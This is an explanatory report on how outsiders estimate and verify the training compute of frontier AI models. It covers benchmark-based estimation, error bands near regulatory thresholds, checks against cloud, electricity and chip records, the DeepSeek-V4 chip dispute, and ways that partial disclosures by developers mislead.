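Estimators also fill gaps by analogy. If Google doesn't name the chips it used, Epoch AI may assume the generation of Google's own chips (TPUs) that was current that year. Guesses like this are fairly safe because they concern common practice, but guessing a model's total compute from related models is riskier.

Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, combines several such guesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about as much as GPT-4. Opus 4 is a larger model, so it almost certainly took more, probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI recorded 1.5 × 10^26 and graded it speculative. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet figure is weak too, because Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores.

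Extrapolating from past models can get even the direction of change wrong. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each new GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and that continuing the pattern would have meant 10^27 FLOP for pre-training GPT-5. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI was under market pressure to release the model and had not yet worked out how to use more compute productively in post-training.

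An outsider relying on OpenAI's budget would have gone wrong in the same way. The company's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

Estimates from a developer's chip supply have a similar problem, because outsiders have to guess how the chips were used. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that the company trained Mythos with around 10^27 FLOP. A company with 200,000 H100s could deliver 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP by running all of them for 90 days at 40% of their 8-bit peak. If it gave the run only half the chips and trained in a 16-bit format,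 the total would be 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The supply itself is also uncertain. In an analysis of who uses the world's AI chips, Epoch AI says it has no great estimate for each of the five best-resourced frontier developers.

### Working backward from benchmark scores

Benchmarks are standard tests of what a model can do, such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and BigCodeBench (programming tasks). Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a score gives some indication of training compute. Epoch AI uses scores to estimate training compute when it knows little about a model's design, data or hardware.

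It first collects scores for models whose training compute is known, such as Llama 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 4. For each benchmark, it then fits an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the scores and the compute. The curve is flat while models are mostly guessing, rises as they improve and levels off as they approach a perfect score. A simple version is:

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, g is the score from guessing, m is the value of x at which the curve is halfway up, and k is its steepness. To estimate the compute of an unknown model, Epoch AI reads the curve in the other direction, which means solving for x:

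x = m + ln((score − g) / (1 − score)) / k

Take an invented four-choice test, so that guessing scores 25%, and suppose that the fit gives m = 24 and k = 1.5.

| Score on the test | Training compute read from the curve |
|---|---|
| 62.5% | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 64.5% | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 95% | 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 97% | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

In the middle of the curve, two extra points on the benchmark raise the compute estimate by 18%, but near the top they more than double it, which takes it past the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A few badly written questions could shift a score by two points, so a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved is almost useless for estimating compute. Using many benchmarks together helps.

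Epoch AI then cross-validates by leaving out some of the scores, repeating the fit and checking that the estimates are still reasonable. This can expose an estimate that depends on one odd result, but it can't show whether a secretive developer's models follow the same curve as the reference models, because those all come from developers whose compute is known.

Finally, Epoch AI combines the result with what it knows about the developer's chips. If the scores suggested 10^27 FLOP but the company's chips could have delivered only 3 × 10^26 in the time available, Epoch would have to lower its estimate.

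Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, since it derived the estimates from those scores. The warning applies to Bachler's question of how much AI progress comes from compute and how much from know-how. The benchmark method assumes a level of know-how to calculate the compute, so its results can't separate the two.

### Why the method is getting worse

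The curve shows how much compute the reference developers would have needed to reach a given score. If another developer can reach it with a third of the compute, the estimate will be three times too high. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by choosing reference models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This requires recent, efficient models with known compute, and the most advanced developers provide few of them.

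Compute estimates can in principle be corrected for average algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many benchmarks on one scale and uses it to estimate how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. Its estimate is higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. But an average provides little information about one company's unpublished methods, which are the most likely reason for its model to be ahead.

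Reinforcement learning causes a second problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins (lower is better). He was responding to OpenAI's proposal that laboratories use loss to limit how fast they advance. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the losses below, along with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

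| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Someone with only the scores would conclude that o3 took far more compute than GPT-4o, and more than GPT-4.5. The losses suggest that o3 and GPT-4o had similar pre-training and that GPT-4.5 had more. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so o3's total should be somewhat higher than GPT-4o's, but a curve fitted mostly to the effects of pre-training can't show how much higher.

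Compute estimates for the Claude models depend heavily on the choice of method. Epoch AI's estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are almost equal, at 3.6 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, although the newer model scores ten points higher. Epoch AI based the first estimate on benchmark scores and the second on the cost remark. If it had used scores for both, its estimate for the newer model would presumably have been higher.

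Outsiders can't reliably estimate compute from the loss figures. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Better data and algorithms also lower the loss without extra compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A surge in compute or a run of better methods could explain the change.

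### The error bands and a model near a threshold

Epoch AI's three grades are 90% ranges, so if errors are equally likely in both directions, the true value has a 5% chance of being above the range and the same chance of being below it. We can use this to calculate how far an estimate must be from 10^26 FLOP for a reader to be 95% sure which side the model is on.

| Grade | Range | Example | Main uncertainty | Surely below 10^26 if the estimate is under | Surely above 10^26 if the estimate is over |
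|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | Llama 3.1 405B | Little, since Meta reported the figures | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 times either way | MedBERT | Number format and use of the chip's matrix units | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | GPT-4 | Chips and training time | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

The table lists Llama 3.1 405B as confident under Epoch AI's rule for directly reported values. The other two examples are Epoch AI's own. MedBERT is a small medical language model that its developers trained for a week on a single V100. At 30% utilization, that is 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP if they used the chip's fast 16-bit units and about 6 × 10^18 if they did not.

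The errors in the last row are so large that speculative estimates are nearly useless for enforcing a threshold. To be 95% sure that a model is above the American threshold, a reader would need a speculative estimate three times as high as Greenblatt's guess for Mythos. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Claude Opus 4, with an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, has only about a 58% chance of being above that threshold and about a 90% chance of being above the European threshold of 10^25. A 90% chance would justify a question from the regulator, but not a finding that the model is above the threshold.

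Epoch AI gives each model one grade, which describes the least certain of its recorded training compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model can therefore have a well-established compute figure but a poor grade because its parameter count is a guess. The grade also doesn't always match the range in the notes. In its notes for Opus 4, Epoch AI estimates that training probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of four, while a speculative grade allows a factor of nearly a thousand.

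### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a burden on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) attributes to him, though only in its subheading, the claim that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading frontier models.

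Four days later, Anthropic made a public statement about training compute, which leading developers rarely do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and one of the researchers behind the 6ND formula, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan repeated the statement in his article and, according to Radar Digital, credited rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the article as adding that many of the models used "considerably less".

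The two claims are at least a factor of ten apart, but both could be true, because Sacks was talking about the leading models and McCandlish about most of the models from one company. If the leading models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold, not 100 times. The threshold would then exempt more of the developers who trail the leaders, which would weaken Sacks's objection.

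The statement is hard to compare with earlier estimates because hardly any cover the same models. The nearest comparison is Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. In *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic built the 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 on the same pre-training as the first Opus 4. If he is right, and if Opus 4.8 is one of the models below 10^26, then Epoch AI's estimate was at least 50% too high, which would not be unusual for a speculative estimate.

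Nesov had earlier made a higher guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 series, and his revision shows how much a single disclosure can change an estimate. Responding to backslashN, he lowered his guess for the model's size from 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion, and for the training data from 120 tokens per active parameter to 60. He now thinks Anthropic used the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000, and a 16-bit format instead of an 8-bit one.

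| | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 78 trillion | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 27 trillion | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Both sets of inputs fit his outside evidence, mainly prices and chip supplies. His only reason to prefer the set with the lower result was Anthropic's statement, and many other combinations of inputs would also give results below 10^26.

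The statement doesn't name the models, and "most" could leave nearly half of the year's releases above 10^26 FLOP. The largest models are the most likely exceptions. Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, used more than 10^26 FLOP, that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. That is compatible with Greenblatt's guess of 10^27 for Mythos, which the statement neither supports nor refutes. Faisal goes too far in concluding that outsiders have long overestimated the cost of the biggest models, because the statement gives no information about those models in particular.

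According to backslashN, McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training, but it is unclear whether it also includes compute used for private synthetic data and teacher models. In the earlier invented example comparing definitions, the European Commission's total was 41% higher than the narrowest one. At that ratio, a model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the narrowest count would be at 1.1 × 10^26 on the Commission's.

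Reused pre-training could make a larger difference. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI keep training existing models instead of starting again for each release. If so, a compute figure for a new release could cover all of the model's training or only the training added since the last release. Epoch AI includes the earlier training, which also counts under the Commission's rule for reused weights.

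The statement worried backslashN because several proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large groups of chips. At 40% of peak 16-bit throughput, a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 325,000 H100s for 90 days, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 33,000, which would be much easier to hide. Nesov replied that the relevant quantity is the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. His guess is that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that, with methods discovered since then, the same result would take about 10^26. Anthropic could settle much of this argument by publishing one training-compute figure for each model.

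### Estimates compared with what developers said

The proper way to test an error band is to publish an estimate before the developer discloses the exact figure, then compare the two. Only a looser comparison is possible for the Claude models, because Anthropic has given a cost range and an upper limit instead of exact figures. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the dataset *Compute-intensive models* lists a benchmark-based estimate of 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP and quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the model cost "a few $10M's" to train. Amodei added that the training did not involve a larger or more expensive model, which rules out one source of hidden compute. The table converts his cost remark into FLOP using the range that Epoch AI applied to a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

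| Model | Outside estimate (FLOP) | What Anthropic's statements imply | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.65 × 10^25, from benchmarks | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 | Between 3.3 times too high and 2.7 times too low |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26, from similar models | Below 10^26, if it shares its pre-training with a model under the limit | At least 1.5 times too high |
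| Claude Opus 4 series | 3 × 10^26, Nesov's earlier guess | Below 10^26, if the statement covers these models | At least 3 times too high |
| Mythos | 10^27, from chip supply | Unknown | Unknown; more than 10 times too high if it is below 10^26 |

The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes, but almost any estimate of the right order of magnitude would have.

The easiest kind of estimate, in which utilization is the only guess, can be tested in hindsight. Epoch AI expects such an estimate to qualify as confident. The next table compares estimates for nine runs with compute figures based on what the developers disclosed. Each estimate ignores what is known about the run's utilization and assumes 40%, the middle of Epoch AI's typical range. For Beam, the estimate uses the number of chips and the length of the run.

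| Training run | Estimate at 40% (FLOP) | From disclosures (FLOP) | Estimate divided by disclosed figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurograf v1, pre-training | 8.1 × 10^21 | 9.1 × 10^21 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 |
| EngGPT2, pre-training | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^22 | 1.9 |
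| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.9 |
| Beam, pre-training | 1.05 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.6 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.3 × 10^23 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 8 |

Three of the nine estimates are off by more than a factor of 3. If a factor of 3 were a true 90% range, only about one should be. Eight of the nine are too high. The sample is small and far from random, since five of the models are Meta's, and the chip-hours for Meta's smallest models may include other work. But the conditions were favorable, because the chips and either the chip-hours or the dates were known in every case. Estimators of frontier models usually lack this information.

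For the leading models, the bands are largely untested. No model on Ritchie's timeline has a developer-reported figure to compare with an estimate, and Epoch AI's guide explains how it assigns the grades but doesn't report how often they have proved right. Companies could make such checks possible at little commercial cost by publishing compute totals for models they no longer rely on to compete, starting with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

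## Checking the figure against evidence the developer does not control

Chip suppliers, local authorities, utilities and cloud providers can all hold records of a large training run. None of them counted the operations, but a verifier can use their records to work out how many the chips could have performed. Most records give only an upper limit on the compute used for the run, because the chips may also have done other work.

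Some limits are much tighter than others. The table gives these limits for the hypothetical laboratory that claimed 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP from 30,000 H100s over 45 days. They are based on the chips running at no more than 74% of their 16-bit peak, the practical maximum that Pedersen and colleagues measured on an H100. The permit and the other records are invented.

| Record | What it shows | Most training compute it allows |
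|---|---|---|
| Building permit | 50 MW of power, enough for about 36,000 H100s | 8.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year |
| Chip sales | 30,000 H100s delivered | 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year |
| Electricity meter | 44.6 GWh over the 45 days | 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Cloud bill | 32.4 million H100-hours | 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The permit and the sales record are consistent with more than ten times the claimed compute, but the meter and the bill give upper bounds within a factor of two of the claim. Either the meter or the bill would show that a 16-bit run stayed below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the run used 8-bit arithmetic, the upper bound would double to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and the records would no longer show whether the run stayed below the threshold.

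An upper limit can refute an exaggerated claim or show that a model stayed below a threshold, but it can't expose an understatement. If the same laboratory had declared 5 × 10^24 FLOP, all four records would look the same, and the laboratory could say that the chips had mostly done other work. To test that explanation, outsiders would need an account of everything the chips did.

### Cloud providers' records

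Cloud providers already collect detailed data on their customers' workloads for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use these data to find out how much computing a customer did and whether it was for training.

The cloud provider can estimate the amount of compute, which is the easier part, by multiplying the number of rented chips by their peak throughput, the rental time and an assumed utilization. It can get a more precise estimate by using the data traffic between chips to infer their activity. Erben and colleagues warn that both methods give only an upper limit on the size of a training run.

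A provider can first check for training by looking at what the customer rented. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks suggest a large training run, because a company that only answers users' questions can run many separate copies of its model, each on a small group of chips. Network traffic gives a finer test. In pre-training, chips across the whole cluster exchange results after every batch, so traffic is regular and continuous, whereas separate copies serving customers exchange little with one another and their workload rises and falls with demand. Erben and colleagues say that providers could detect such differences with written rules or a trained classifier.

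Reinforcement learning makes training harder to recognize. Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that it spends most of its time generating possible answers on independent copies of a model, much as a company does when it serves customers. A classifier that recognized only the model updates would have missed about four-fifths of the chips in Beam's reinforcement learning.

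A cloud provider's records are less independent when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out chips and develop their own models. If a developer trains in its own data centers, there may be no cloud provider for outsiders to ask.

A developer could also divide its work among several providers so that none of them sees the total. To add up the parts, a regulator would have to know who each provider's customer was. Erben and colleagues describe "know your customer" rules similar to those that banks follow to prevent money laundering. Providers would identify any customer renting more than a set amount of compute and, if the customer is a company, the people who ultimately own it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in 2025, called for a basic version covering foreign customers of American cloud companies.

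European regulators would have trouble getting the records because about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. Confidentiality is another obstacle, since records detailed enough to identify a training run could also reveal how a developer trains its models. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud providers for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. That would deal with most objections about confidentiality and jurisdiction, but a developer could hide some of its compute by submitting one provider's records and not mentioning another provider.

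### Electricity use

Epoch AI estimates the power used in training by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power and then by two factors. The first, 1.82, covers the rest of the server. Nvidia's DGX H100 server draws 10.2 kW, but its eight chips account for only 5.6 kW, at 700 W each. The second, 1.08, covers cooling and other uses in the building, and comes from Google's reports on its data centers. For the 16,384 H100s that Meta used in training Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation is:

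16,384 × 700 W × 1.82 × 1.08 = 22.5 MW

This comes to 1.376 kW per chip, so a verifier with a meter reading can run the formula backwards:

chip-hours = energy in kWh / 1.376

At rated power, the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta reported would have required 42.4 GWh of electricity. A verifier who found 42.4 GWh on the utility's meter would calculate the same number of hours at that power.

But chips draw less than their rated power when they are waiting for data, so a verifier who ignores this will calculate too few chip-hours. The next table shows what the verifier would infer if the true number were 30.84 million chip-hours. In the middle column, the power used by the rest of the server falls in proportion to the power used by the chips, while in the last column it stays at its full level.

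| Average chip power, as a share of its rating | Inferred chip-hours if the rest of the server scales down | Inferred chip-hours if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.8 million | 30.8 million |
| 90% | 27.8 million (10% too low) | 29.1 million (5% too low) |
| 80% | 24.7 million (20% too low) | 27.5 million (11% too low) |
| 60% | 18.5 million (40% too low) | 24.1 million (22% too low) |

To get an upper limit on chip-hours, the verifier has to divide the energy used by the lowest plausible power per chip, not the rated power. The upper limit on operations is safer, because the H100 that reached 74% of its peak had already slowed down to stay within its power cap. A developer could still exceed that limit somewhat by deliberately running its chips at lower speeds, which takes less energy per operation.

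An inefficient building causes the opposite error. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.23 for data centers in 2008 and earlier. A verifier who assumed 1.08 for a building whose factor was really 1.23 would overestimate chip-hours by 14%.

These errors are small compared with the error from a meter that covers more than the training run. A reading for a whole site includes other customers' servers and other jobs on the same chips, so Erben and colleagues say the energy data would have to be sufficiently detailed. The EU AI Act requires developers to document a model's energy consumption, but it accepts an estimate. A verifier needs a meter reading, because if the developer made the estimate by multiplying chip-hours by rated power, dividing it by rated power will only recover the developer's own chip-hour figure.

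H100s running at 74% of their 16-bit peak would need about 3.8 million chip-hours and 5.2 GWh to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If all of a developer's H100s together used less than 5.2 GWh during a project, the model almost certainly stayed below the threshold. For 8-bit training, the figure is 2.6 GWh.

### Satellite images, permits and chip sales

Satellite images can show how large a data center is, how much cooling equipment it has and when construction finished. Permits and grid connections can show how much power it may draw. A verifier can use this evidence to rule out some claims. By Epoch AI's formula, 30,000 H100s need about 41 MW, so a developer couldn't have run them all at full power in a building with a 10 MW supply.

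A developer's total computing capacity is very weak evidence of how much compute it used to train a particular model. Erben and colleagues cite Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. That many chips could perform 2.0 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at 74% of their 16-bit peak, about 50 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,384 chips, less than 5% of the announced number.

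Erben and colleagues think this evidence is better suited to finding developers that might have undeclared runs. Few organizations own clusters large enough to cross the threshold, and the clusters are geographically concentrated, so a regulator could keep a map of them using public announcements, mandatory reports and, if necessary, satellite images or energy tracking. Erben and colleagues consider monitoring without the owner's cooperation intrusive and would reserve it for developers suspected of persistent false reporting.

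A map of computing clusters is only useful if it includes those large enough to train the models being checked. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Meta trained a model at nearly four times the European training-compute threshold on 16,384 chips with a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about a sixth of the order's reporting threshold.

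Sales records could fill some of the gaps, and Erben and colleagues suggest requiring chip vendors to disclose large transactions. But a sales record identifies the first buyer, who may resell the chips or rent them to someone else. The $3 billion of chips that smugglers apparently moved to China through Malaysia would appear in such records as ordinary sales to another country. Most chip vendors are also outside the EU, so European regulators would again depend on other governments.

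### Whistleblowers

An employee may know things that bills and meters don't record, such as how many tokens a model processed, what else the chips were doing, or whether the company left a run out of its declaration. Whistleblowers are therefore the only one of these sources that could establish the actual amount of training compute rather than a limit on it.

The EU's whistleblower directive already covers reports of AI Act violations. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider whether the directive is enough, and describe a program with anonymous channels and protection from retaliation for employees of both developers and cloud providers. Documents would be much more useful than recollections, because a verifier could compare a leaked job-scheduler log with the cloud bill but could not check an anonymous statement that a run was larger than declared.

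### The dispute over DeepSeek-V4

The public argument in 2026 about the type of chip used for DeepSeek-V4 relied heavily on unnamed sources. The model's published parameter and token counts could not settle it.

*DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's technical report, provides the figures behind the estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it gives 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But it doesn't give the type of chip, number of chips or chip-hours, although DeepSeek disclosed all three for V3. It mentions only that DeepSeek tested one method of exchanging data between experts on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips. The speedups it reports for that method are for running models, so they don't show which chips DeepSeek used for pre-training.

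Very different sets of chips could have done the work. The table shows how many of each chip would be needed to perform 9.7 × 10^24 operations in 75 days. The Nvidia counts are based on an assumed 35% utilization of peak 16-bit throughput. The Huawei count is based on Cunningham's estimate that a GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, delivers eight to ten times the training throughput of an Ascend 910C or 950DT.

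| Chip | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | About 4,300 |
| Nvidia GB300 | About 1,900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C or 950DT | About 15,000 to 19,000 |

Even the last row is possible. According to a leaked transcript that Cunningham analyzes, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips.

The allegations began before the release. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarizes a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers had brought Blackwell chips to China for DeepSeek's next model. The smugglers supposedly installed the chips in data centers abroad, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled and shipped them. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", but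 that it pursued any tip.

In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which US rules barred from export to China. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government knew, according to the Reuters story carried by Arab News. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips. The official also expected it to claim publicly that it had used Huawei chips, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. Anyone who believed this prediction would discount a later claim by DeepSeek that it had used Huawei chips.

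When DeepSeek released V4 in April, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips for training, and Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* presented the model as avoiding Nvidia's supply chain entirely. The technical report supports neither statement. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek had said that it optimized the model for Ascend, and Huawei had said that its systems would support it. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips were used for some of the training, which may refer only to post-training.

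Independent analysts mostly concluded that DeepSeek had still pre-trained the model on Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk thought this probable, but also cited Chinese reporting that a move from Nvidia to Ascend had delayed the release. Cunningham found that 16,000 Ascend chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its post-training, but that this did not establish that DeepSeek had pre-trained the model on Huawei chips. Liang's remarks also support the analysts' conclusion. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, he told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, months after V4's release.

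The strongest technical evidence came in November, from the model's weights. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes how the group recovered traces of these numbers from published weights and searched for hardware settings that would reproduce them. V4-Flash matched Nvidia's Blackwell B200 or B300, which have 148 processor cores, and V4-Pro matched the Blackwell GB200 or GB300, which have 152.

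The group tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it was right every time. The group also reproduced the V4-Flash match on physical Blackwell chips. The only alternative it could identify was specially configured AMD chips, which the United States also restricts. It ruled them out for V4-Flash and considered them very unlikely for V4-Pro.

The match identifies only the chips that generated the starting values, and generating them is a tiny part of training. DeepSeek could have generated those values on Blackwell chips and trained the model on others, but it had no obvious reason to, so the US official's claim about the type of chip is probably true. The match doesn't support the claim about Inner Mongolia, because weights don't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. Unemployment Labs says its findings do not establish a violation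 of export controls. Now that the method is public, other developers could defeat it by generating the starting values on a different chip.

Unemployment Labs estimates that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000. It calculated this from the parameters and tokens DeepSeek reported, so the estimate can't confirm the compute figure. Chip-hours from DeepSeek would help, as would an electricity bill, because power draw depends on which chips were used and how many. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips would draw about 23 MW, while 1,900 GB300s would probably draw well under 10 MW.

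### Meituan's 50,000 chips

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If this is true, a Chinese company has already completed a very large training run without Nvidia chips. Meituan has published enough for an outsider to calculate the training compute but not enough to check the number of chips.

The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which an average of 48 billion are active for each token, and Meituan reports more than 35 trillion training tokens. The parameter-based estimate is 6 × 4.8 × 10^10 × 3.5 × 10^13, or 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold of 10^25. An average of 47.5 billion active parameters, which also rounds to 48 billion, would give 9.98 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

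Meituan doesn't name the chip but says each one had less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB. Cunningham therefore rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950 series, which have more memory, and suggests the 64 GB Ascend 910B or something similar. Assuming 30% utilization and allowing for failures and restarts, he estimates 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips.

At that pace, each chip would have averaged about 69 trillion useful operations per second, roughly a sixth of the 400 trillion that Meta reported for each H100. That is believable for a weaker chip. But 25,000 chips running for twice as long at the same speed per chip would have done the same computation. Meituan has disclosed neither the length of the run nor the utilization, so the calculation shows only that 50,000 chips could have trained the model.

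Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat's weights. This is consistent with Meituan's account, but it doesn't show which chips the company used or how many. For outsiders to check the training-compute figure, Meituan would have to publish the type of chip and the chip-hours, and the data center's operator would have to confirm how many chips were running.

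## How partial disclosures can mislead and how that shows

A developer can have reasons to make its training compute look small or large. The most obvious reason for a low figure is legal, and Erben and colleagues worry that some providers will under-report a model's compute, or not declare the model at all, to avoid the duties that come with crossing the European threshold. A low figure also makes the developer look efficient. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei attributes a fall of about 17% in Nvidia's share price to the attention that DeepSeek's R1 model attracted in January 2025. Many people believed at the time that DeepSeek had matched American models for about $6 million.

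A developer with restricted chips may also want to hide how many it has. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis newsletter analysis, accused DeepSeek of leaving R1's compute out of its paper to hide its chip count.

High figures can impress investors, rivals and recruits. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek's job advertisements boasted of access to tens of thousands of chips, so the company had reason to look rich in compute to applicants but frugal to American officials. Regulation could also give developers a reason to report high figures. Erben and colleagues consider, as one option, setting the legal threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, but warn that leading laboratories might then time or shape their disclosures to move it. If a laboratory reported 10^27 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26, the threshold would rise from 3 × 10^25 to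 10^26, and some of the laboratory's smaller models might then escape the rules.

Understatement is the harder problem for a verifier, because most outside records give only an upper limit.

### Misleading without a false number

Many misleading disclosures contain only true statements. The developer leaves something out, or reports one quantity where readers expect another.

| What the developer reports | How a reader goes wrong | Size of the effect | Field that would expose it |
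|---|---|---|---|
| The final run only | Takes it for the whole project | 4 to 10 times at three companies, over 25 times for Moshi | Chip-hours spent on development |
| Some stages of training | Takes them for all the training | 20 times for DeepSeek-R1's $294,000 | Chip-hours for every stage, including the base model's |
| Chip-hours without the number format | Uses the wrong peak throughput | 2 times on an H100, about 4 times on a V100 | Number format and peak used |
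| Dataset size | Takes it for training tokens | 3 times if the model processed the data three times | Tokens processed, counting repeats |
| Dollars | Guesses the rental price and utilization to get FLOP | 4.7 times between the lowest and highest result for DeepSeek-V3 | Chip type, chip-hours and utilization |
| "Below X" | Takes X for the figure | No limit; 10 times if the true figure is a tenth of X | A figure for each named model |
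| The largest of several combined models | Takes it for the sum | 10 times for ten equal models | Training compute of each component |

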